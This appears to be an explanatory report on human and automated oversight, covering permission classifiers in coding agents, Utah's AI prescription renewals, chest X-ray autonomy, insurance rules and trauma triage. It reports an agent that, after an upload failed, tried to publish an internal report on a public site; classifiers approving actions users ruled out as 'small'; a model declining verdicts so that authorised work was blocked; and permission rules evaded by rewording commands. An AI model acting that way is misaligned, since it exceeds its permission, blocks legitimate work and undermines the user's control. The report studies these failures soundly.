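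*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. The Claude Code figure is rough, because its classifier missed 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions on two later passes.

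Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, the user had not said that only their own files should be deleted. Stronger models could not supply the missing rule. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell to one in 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict on any of the cases that reached the slower pass. The product treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

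When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request to state what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. They then reran all the tasks from the start with the sentence included, and no agent attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. They wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real users, who forget details, should expect smaller improvements.

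| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
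| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

Some misses remained even when the request stated the limits. In one run, Codex approved 22 of the 84 unauthorised actions, even though it had rated 16 of the 22 as poorly authorised. In its reasons for 15 of those 16, it wrote that the action was reversible, limited or small. In effect, the classifier applied the argument that an error that does little harm needs no check to actions the user had expressly ruled out.

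### Why people approve what they should refuse

Fatigue only partly explains why the testers missed so many dangerous commands, since they refused just 17% of them even early in a session. Another reason is that a permission prompt usually shows a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned prompts off or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

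*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an account in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job well. A permission prompt guarantees only the power to intervene. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study used workshops rather than a controlled trial and did not measure a detection rate.

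Results for human review were less discouraging in a controlled study outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence.

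The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Its members let through 148 of a possible 245 overreaching actions, so they blocked about 40%. That was 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, which puts those two groups at roughly 60% and 54%. The gap between those two is well within the study's margin of error. Most of the standing rules (114 of 140) were set to "ask", which returned the decision to the person as a prompt, and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that got through.

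That looks like automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes. But Yan's participants, who blocked 60% of overreach, did far better than Anthropic's testers. They answered at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, about matters they understood. More than a third of the actions they saw were wrong, which gives a reviewer a reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session. How much a person catches evidently depends heavily on how many cases they see and how the system presents them, so an operator cannot look up a single figure and use it as the reviewer's accuracy.

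Showing people fewer cases can make a system safer, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If this person reviews 100 commands, one of which is dangerous, the chance of stopping it is 11%. If a filter sends only the 50 most suspicious commands, and has a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the chance of stopping it rises to 15%, and the reviewer has half as many commands to check.

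### Moving review to where people pay attention

Programmers already shift their attention in this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent as it works, or check the result afterwards, depending on the stakes, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. Salerno and colleagues caution designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often.

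Plans are an obvious place for review. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. One plan replaces many prompts and describes the work in terms of its purpose. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that users read plans, but weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step, because users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. Anthropic does not report testing this by planting a dangerous step in a plan.

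A plan also cannot cover what the agent does when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer would not have found that step in the plan. The classifier blocked the attempt, so plan review works best with an automatic check on individual commands.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the user's most valuable contribution may come even earlier, in stating at the start which files, jobs and services the agent may touch. The classifier lacks this information, and one sentence supplying it helped more than a better model could. Users also need to provide this oversight only once, while they are still thinking about the task, instead of at the fiftieth prompt.

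Some actions still deserve individual human approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from Anthropic's customers, who are hardly a neutral sample but made similar exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each command by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Claude Code lets users require a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, but Anthropic warns that these rules match a command's wording, so the same action written differently can run without a prompt.

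The evidence supports replacing routine prompts with a classifier for obvious dangers, because the people answering the prompts stop so few dangerous actions. But it does not support leaving the user out altogether, because the classifier does little better than chance on ambiguous requests and only the user can say whose files are involved. An operator who removes the prompts should use some of the time saved to set clear limits, have someone read the plans, and keep a few approvals for irreversible actions.

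## Cases where AI decides one side alone

Claude Code's classifier approves some actions and blocks others. Some organisations let a machine make only one of these two decisions and leave the other to people, so that the machine can make only one kind of error without review.

| Case | What the machine may do alone | Error said to do little harm | Who bears that error | What happens to the other cases |
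|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions in Utah (planned) | Renew an existing prescription | Renewing a drug that a doctor would have questioned | The patient | A physician decides |
| Chest X-rays (on trial) | Report a film as normal | Calling a normal film abnormal | The radiologist, who has to read it | A radiologist reads the film |
| Health insurance in California | Approve a treatment | Paying for unneeded care | The insurer and, through premiums, its customers | A licensed clinician decides |
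| Visitor visas in Canada | Find an applicant eligible | Passing someone who does not qualify | The Canadian public | An officer reviews the whole file |

With prescriptions, insurance and visas, the AI's unchecked errors are the kind said to do little harm. With X-rays, a radiologist reads every film that the software calls abnormal, so the unchecked errors are the more harmful kind, missed diseases.

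### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, which no other US state had allowed. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Renewals make up about 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and delays leave patients without their medicine. A mistaken renewal looks minor by comparison, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient is already taking it.

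The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The system also looks up the patient's prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacies' dispensing records. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances.

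The system must escalate a request to a physician if the information conflicts, if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician. But if the system cannot confirm who a patient is or read the label, the patient gets neither a renewal nor a physician, only an email address for technical support.

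Published accounts differ on how long physicians will keep checking the renewals. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will cover only a 10% sample. The signed agreement supports neither account. It sets out three phases:

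1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The 250 patients are therefore a total for the whole drug list, and some drugs may account for very few of them. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures for the first two phases.

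In the second and third phases, physicians check renewals only after the system has issued them, at first all of them and later a sample. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. Many descriptions of the system as already renewing prescriptions autonomously were therefore premature. The agreement lasts 12 months from 24 October 2025, when signing was complete, and the pilot can continue beyond that only under a single extension of up to another 12 months.

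### The first results from Utah

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

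Applied to 1,000 requests, those percentages give the following picture.

| The system's answer | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute.

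The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. A physician reading a transcript can notice that the system didn't ask a question, but can't see a kidney result in another clinic's files. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair reason not to expect perfect agreement, but two physicians who lack the same record can agree and both be wrong.

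The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it moves on, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter in a later pilot with a company called Legion, whose system also renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fail the first of those tests at 91%, and at 97% too. (Even a pass on 250 cases would say little about rare, serious errors.)

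These results give a rough break-even point for review. If the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted were all wrong, and review stops every one, a physician has to read about 33 recommended renewals to prevent one wrong one. Review is worthwhile if preventing a wrong renewal is worth more than the effort of 33 reviews. If all 65 renewals that the first physician questioned were wrong, the figure falls to 11.

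Whether preventing a wrong renewal is worth 33 reviews depends on the drug. The list runs from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Preventing an unnecessary month of vitamin D probably isn't worth that many reviews, but preventing a month of apixaban for someone with signs of internal bleeding is worth far more. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months in, Doctronic itself rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is encouraging, but a physician had approved every prescription in those three months.

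The 87 needless escalations are the clearest example of an error that does little harm, since each takes a few minutes of a physician's time and makes the patient wait. The state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the system also got better at telling needless escalations from justified ones, this would move some of the 193 justified ones into automatic renewal, though the published results do not show how many.

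### The records that the system cannot see

Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic is not required to see a patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied in a memorandum of 6 May. It first conceded that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, while a medical record may also show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

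The Office then argued that many ordinary renewals happen without this information. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests while barely looking at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs without having patients' earlier records. Utah's rules let a pharmacist give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that these services do not meet.

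But the Office also acknowledged the weakness of that comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records matter most in long-term illness, because whether a dose is still right depends on what has changed since the last visit. The Office accepted in the memorandum that long-term illness is "the same use case the Doctronic pilot targets".

The Office considered three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. That would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The loosest would leave the terms unchanged. The Office chose the middle option, which requires Doctronic to recommend one of those two steps on the patient's first or second visit and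 to record the reason if the patient declines.

One of the Office's three reasons for this choice was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list attached to the agreement contradicts this, because it includes metformin, several statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the Office says that kidney results are relevant to metformin and liver results to statins, and it lists thyroid tests among the useful information missing from a dispensing record.

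Another reason was that ordinary renewals are based on similarly little information. That is true of some services, but it conflicts with the Office's own admission about long-term illness. The last reason was that the pilot would produce valuable data. It may well do so, but the data would benefit the state and future patients, while current patients bear the risk.

The Office also relied on a physician's review of every renewal in the first phase. This review makes the missing records less dangerous for now, but it cannot justify the later phases, in which nobody reviews a renewal before it takes effect.

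The more persuasive part of the memorandum deals with individual drugs. The Office proposed to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the system would have to ask about bleeding, warning signs in the nervous system, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician at about 90 days and have current lab values on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the Office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules concentrate review where a false positive would do the most harm, which a single rule for 190 drugs cannot do.

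### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). According to TechTarget, it also argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works.

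The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also stressed the limits on what the system may do, the monthly reports, and their power to cancel the agreement. The physician's review is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it leaves the board's objection to autonomous renewal largely unanswered because the later phases remove that review. The state invited the board to examine the data, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

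Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, identified a harm that error rates don't measure. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her commentary, explaining that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. Even when a renewal is correct, the patient can miss a visit at which a doctor would have found another problem. The agreement limits this harm by requiring a visit after a set number of renewals. Mello also criticised the thin evidence from before the launch and the lack of any planned independent evaluation, though Utah has since begun one.

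In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. He wants common standards that an AI system must meet before it practises, much as doctors need a licence.

Patients would also have borne much of the financial cost of a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. That clinician has less reason to worry about an error than an ordinary prescriber.

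In comparing the two errors, the state's memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicine as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including its price. More important, those deaths are a reason to make renewals easier, and the system already does that with a physician approving each one. Dropping that approval saves at most the physician's time and whatever wait the check adds. Anyone defending the later phases has to show that this saving outweighs the errors the physician would have stopped.

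Utah has meanwhile extended the same approach to first prescriptions. In a pilot that began in September 2026, the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe creams and other topical treatments for acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 daily after the system has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Because a first prescription changes a patient's treatment, the argument for low harm rests on the pilot's limits. The system can choose only from approved options, and oral drugs and severe acne are excluded.

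Federal law could still interfere with either pilot. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules.

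### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, but a radiologist still has to read them. Several companies want their software to report the clearly normal ones without human review and pass the rest to a radiologist. If the software wrongly flags a normal film as abnormal, a radiologist reads it, as they would have done without the software. The operator can therefore set the software to clear only films that it rates as almost certainly normal.

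A system that misses very few abnormal chest films can also clear very few normal ones. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023), an early Danish study, tested commercial software on the films of 1,529 hospital patients. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 films abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed only one of the 617 with a critical finding. The hospitals' original reports had caught about 72% of the abnormal films. But the software correctly cleared only 120 normal films, or 7.8% of the total, so it would have saved the radiologists little work.

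It also cleared 10 abnormal films, so 1 in 13 of the 130 films that would have gone unread was abnormal. The same 10 errors give a sensitivity of 99.1%, which sounds much safer. The proportion was high partly because nearly three quarters of all the patients studied had an abnormal film, many of them with findings that were not urgent.

A second Danish study, Plesner and colleagues' *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured how much sensitivity falls as the software clears more films. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, the software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable films, and at 98% it could clear 52.7%. The study also set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%. The two then had the same miss rate, but 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. Comparing sensitivity alone would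 therefore have hidden a difference in M, the cost of a miss.

A much larger British trial in 2026 was silent, meaning that the software read the films but its results did not affect anyone's care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 National Health Service films as normal, about a fifth. Those included 31 clinically significant misses.

Removing review affects only the 12,422 films that would go unread, and the 31 misses are 0.25% of those, or about 1 in 400. The rate across all the films, including the 50,661 that radiologists would still read, is about a fifth of that, at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,035. This lower rate is useful for estimating how many patients in the whole service would be affected.

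A radiologist who read all the cleared films would find one significant miss for every 400 readings. Reading them is worthwhile if catching one such miss justifies more than about 400 readings. Using the 0.05% figure instead would raise the break-even point to about 2,000 readings and make autonomy look far safer than it is.

The figure of 400 assumes that the radiologist finds all 31 misses and never raises a false alarm. If the radiologist finds only three quarters of them, the break-even rises to about 530 readings. If the radiologist also wrongly questions 2% of the normal films, and each false alarm leads to follow-up that costs as much as 10 readings, the break-even rises to about 640. Because 31 misses is a small sample, the true break-even could be anywhere from about 280 to 590 readings, even before those adjustments.

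The calculation also assumes that the trial found every significant miss, that one average adequately represents 31 different findings, and that patients at other hospitals resemble those in the trial. If the software and the people who judged its answers overlooked the same tumour, it is not among the 31, and the true break-even is lower. Because the trial was silent, it could not measure how doctors respond to an automatic normal report. A doctor who trusts the report may, for example, stop looking for the cause of a cough.

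If a reading takes two minutes, 400 take a little over 13 hours. The harm from finding a lung cancer six months late could easily outweigh 13 hours of a radiologist's time, so on this arithmetic a department with enough radiologists should go on reading the cleared films. In a department with a backlog, those 13 hours could go to films that the software has flagged, some of which show urgent disease and have been waiting for days. Reading the cleared films would prolong that wait, and the resulting harm may make leaving them unread the better choice.

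A department could also read the cleared films last instead of never. This keeps most of the benefit of review and lets the urgent films go first, but it saves no reading time. A week's delay matters little for a slow-growing tumour, though it would be too long for a collapsed lung.

### Machines that approve and people who refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

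The law does not similarly ban automatic approval. Its sentence about who may determine medical necessity refers to an older provision that reserves only denials and changes for clinicians, although the sentence could cover approvals too if read alone. An insurer can therefore let software approve a request that no person has read.

The reasoning is that a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. A wrong approval can also hurt the patient, for example if it leads to an unnecessary operation. Patients can appeal refusals, but few do. In a 2023 lawsuit, the families of two patients alleged that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care too early. According to their complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If those figures are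 right, the right to appeal protected very few patients.

Requiring a person to make each refusal does not guarantee that anyone reads the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software helped them by flagging mismatches between a diagnosis and a treatment. SB 1120 sets a higher standard by listing what the clinician has to consider, but to know whether insurers meet it, a regulator has to check how long reviews take and which records reviewers open.

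The word "delay" covers a less obvious problem. If software approves 70% of requests within seconds and sends the rest to a clinician, a patient in the second group has not been refused anything but may wait days for a treatment the software could have approved. California already limits the wait to five business days for a routine request and 72 hours for an urgent one. It is less clear from the text whether a slower queue within those limits counts as a delay by the software.

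SB 1120 also lets the insurer set the threshold for automatic approval. It bars AI from refusing cases but does not require it to approve any. An insurer pays for every wrong approval but bears little of the harm when a patient waits, so it has a reason to approve fewer cases automatically than patients would want.

Canada's immigration department uses a similar division for visitor visas. It began using the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and extended it in 2022 to applications from all countries. The system combines rules written by experienced officers with patterns that machine learning finds in past decisions. It sorts applications by complexity and finds the most routine applicants eligible without an officer's assessment. Eligibility includes whether the visitor is likely to leave Canada on time. An officer still checks these applicants for criminal or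 security problems and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess all other applications, and the system cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

A wrong finding of eligibility may let in someone who overstays, but a border officer can still question that person on arrival. If a wrong refusal makes someone miss a wedding or a funeral, no later decision can repair that. The department therefore justifies the system on the grounds that it can only help an applicant.

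Critics, including immigration lawyers, object that a faster route for some applicants can leave the others worse off. Those who do not qualify may wait longer, and officers may view them with more suspicion because the system did not select them. Past decisions also shape who qualifies, so if officers used to be harsher on applicants from one country, fewer people from that country may get the automatic finding.

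Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of deserving applicants, or 35 people. Now suppose the system finds 400 of the deserving applicants eligible by itself. Officers see the other 600, of whom only half deserve a visa. If they stay as careful as before, they wrongly refuse 15 people. If they become more suspicious and their error rate for deserving applicants rises to 10%, they wrongly refuse 30.

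Wrong refusals have still fallen in total, from 35 to 30, and the department can truthfully report this. But the 300 deserving applicants the system does not approve now each have a 10% chance of a wrong refusal, twice what it was before, while the other 400 benefit.

The extra suspicion would also be a mistake in reasoning, because the system reached its result from the same application the officer is about to read. An officer who finds the applicant's travel history thin, and then treats the lack of an automatic finding as a further reason for doubt, may be counting the same weakness twice.

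The department could make this less likely by also sending officers a random share of the applications that the system would have found eligible, unmarked among the others. An officer could then no longer assume that the system had doubts about the file they were reviewing. Waiting times are easier to check. If officers spend the time they save on the remaining applications, those applicants should get their answers sooner. But if the department cuts staff instead, they may wait just as long or longer.

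## What over-triage costs

Few organisations have measured the effects of the error they consider less serious. Trauma care is an exception. Its rules have long allowed ambulance crews to take some people with minor injuries to specialist hospitals, because taking fewer would mean missing more patients with serious injuries. Researchers have since estimated how much this policy costs and how many lives are lost because of it.

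### Why trauma systems accept over-triage

In the United States, an ambulance crew can take an injured person to an ordinary emergency department or to a trauma centre, which has surgeons and other specialists available around the clock. The crew has minutes to decide, using a list of warning signs such as a stab wound to the chest or an inability to follow commands. Taking a lightly injured person to the trauma centre is over-triage, and taking a seriously injured person to an ordinary hospital is under-triage.

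The American College of Surgeons sets targets of at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) explains why the targets differ so much. In a landmark study, seriously injured adults treated at level 1 trauma centres, the most capable kind, had a 20% lower death rate in hospital and a 25% lower death rate over the first year than those treated at ordinary hospitals. Over-triage, by contrast, wastes scarce resources, so trauma systems chose to tolerate more of it.

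Trauma systems tend to meet the lenient target for over-triage and miss the strict one for under-triage. A systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite found over-triage of 12% to 31% and under-triage of 14% to 34%. Improvements may not last. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) examined 281,268 injured patients in a large regional system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% as soon as new criteria came in, then rose by 2.4% a year for five years, which undid most of the gain.

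The percentages are easy to misread because "over-triage" can mean either the false positive rate, which the 35% target uses, or the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 41 of every 1,000 injured people have serious injuries, and a system exactly meets both targets. It sends 39 of the 41 to a trauma centre, along with 336 of the other 959. Its over-triage rate is 90% by the second definition.

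Nordestgaard, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*, used the second definition and found over-triage of 81% to 95% among children at four Danish trauma centres. That sounds far worse than the American target, but it could come from triage that is just as accurate. (Injury scores were also missing for more than half of the children.)

The number of false alarms avoided for each extra miss depends on which warning sign is relaxed. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a study at a Swiss trauma centre, estimated the effect of no longer calling out the trauma team for every car or truck occupant in a crash. The centre would avoid 257 needless call-outs and miss 8 more serious injuries, a ratio of 32 to 1. Tightening the criterion for reduced consciousness would avoid only 28 call-outs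 and miss 9 injuries, or about 3 to 1. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless call-out, the centre should drop the first criterion and keep the second as it is, whereas a general policy of erring on the safe side would keep both.

### The price of one needless trip

*The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) analysed 301,214 injured people whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western United States between 2006 and 2008. Only 4.1% had serious injuries. After adjustment for differences between patients, treating a minor injury cost $4,833 more at a level 1 trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital.

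Under the triage criteria, 248,342 of these people were low risk, and 97.9% of them had no serious injury. Yet 85,155 of the low-risk patients (34.3%) went to a major trauma centre. Newgard and colleagues estimated that sending all of them to ordinary hospitals instead would save up to $136.7 million a year across the seven regions. Redirecting half would save about half as much, and they put the savings in their most limited scenario at $12.8 million.

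However, over-cautious triage accounted for little of that money. The criteria had correctly rated nearly all of the 85,155 patients as low risk, and the patients went to trauma centres largely because they asked to or because the centre was close. A higher threshold for flagging patients would not have kept them away. The criteria flagged 52,872 people, of whom 45,663 had no serious injury. The $136.7 million excludes these false alarms, although the extra cost of treating a minor injury applies to them too.

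The real saving may also be smaller than the estimate. Newgard and colleagues could not tell why trauma centres cost more. If the extra money pays for surgeons who are on duty whether or not a patient arrives, sending the patient elsewhere does not save it. The study also puts the largest saving, $136.7 million a year, at 40.6% of all acute care costs for these patients, but its average cost of $9,651 per patient implies about 14%.

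The $4,833 figure is the most useful one for a decision about human review, because over-triage enters the break-even calculation as F, the cost of a false positive. If a doctor could check a crew's choice of hospital by phone for $50, a needless trip would cost about 97 times as much as a check, far above the break-even ratio of about 1.4 in the earlier worked example. Over-triage therefore costs much more than a phone call, even though it costs much less than a death. The check would still be worthwhile only if the call were quick and the doctor rarely overruled a crew that was right, because any delay or wrong diversion harms the people who do need a trauma centre.

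### What it costs to save one more life

Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY calculation multiplies the years a person lives by a score for their quality of life, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to death (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022, *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*). Ten years at a score of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A health system can divide a policy's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces, then compare the resulting cost per QALY with the most it is willing to pay for one.

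*Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* (2016) modeled three triage strategies using data on 79,937 adults in six western regions. It counted a strategy as good value if it cost less than $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per QALY gained, compared with moderate sensitivity | Lives per year, compared with current practice | Cost per year, compared with current practice |
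|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 98.6% | 17.1% | $1,317,333 | 3.7 more | $8.78 million more |
| Current practice | 87.2% | 64.0% | $88,000 | – | – |
| Moderate sensitivity | 71.2% | 66.5% | – | 5.2 fewer | $781,616 less |

The high-sensitivity strategy meets the national target for under-triage by flagging 83% of people without serious injuries, far above the 35% limit on over-triage. It also costs more than 13 times the model's threshold for good value.

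The cost per person is small. The data cover about 26,600 patients a year, so $8.78 million comes to roughly $330 each. But the change would save only 3.7 of those patients a year, or one in 7,200, so each life saved would cost about $2.4 million.

Raising triage sensitivity benefits few people because serious injuries are rare and current practice already catches most of them. If 41 in 1,000 patients have serious injuries, moving from current practice to high sensitivity flags about 5 more of them, along with 450 more people who do not need a trauma centre. Most of those 5 would have survived at an ordinary hospital.

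Earlier steps towards caution cost much less per life saved. Compared with the moderate strategy, current practice saves 5.2 more lives a year for an extra $781,616, or about $150,000 per life. The next 3.7 lives cost nearly 16 times as much each. A miss may always be equally bad, but preventing one takes more and more false alarms as caution increases. An operator who knows only that misses are much worse than false alarms therefore cannot tell how much caution is justified.

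Research on children has found similar results. *Cost-effectiveness of field trauma triage among injured children* (2021) modelled a strategy that raised sensitivity from 87.4% to 97.3% but lowered specificity from 82.3% to 46.1%, and estimated that it cost $476,396 per quality-adjusted life year gained.

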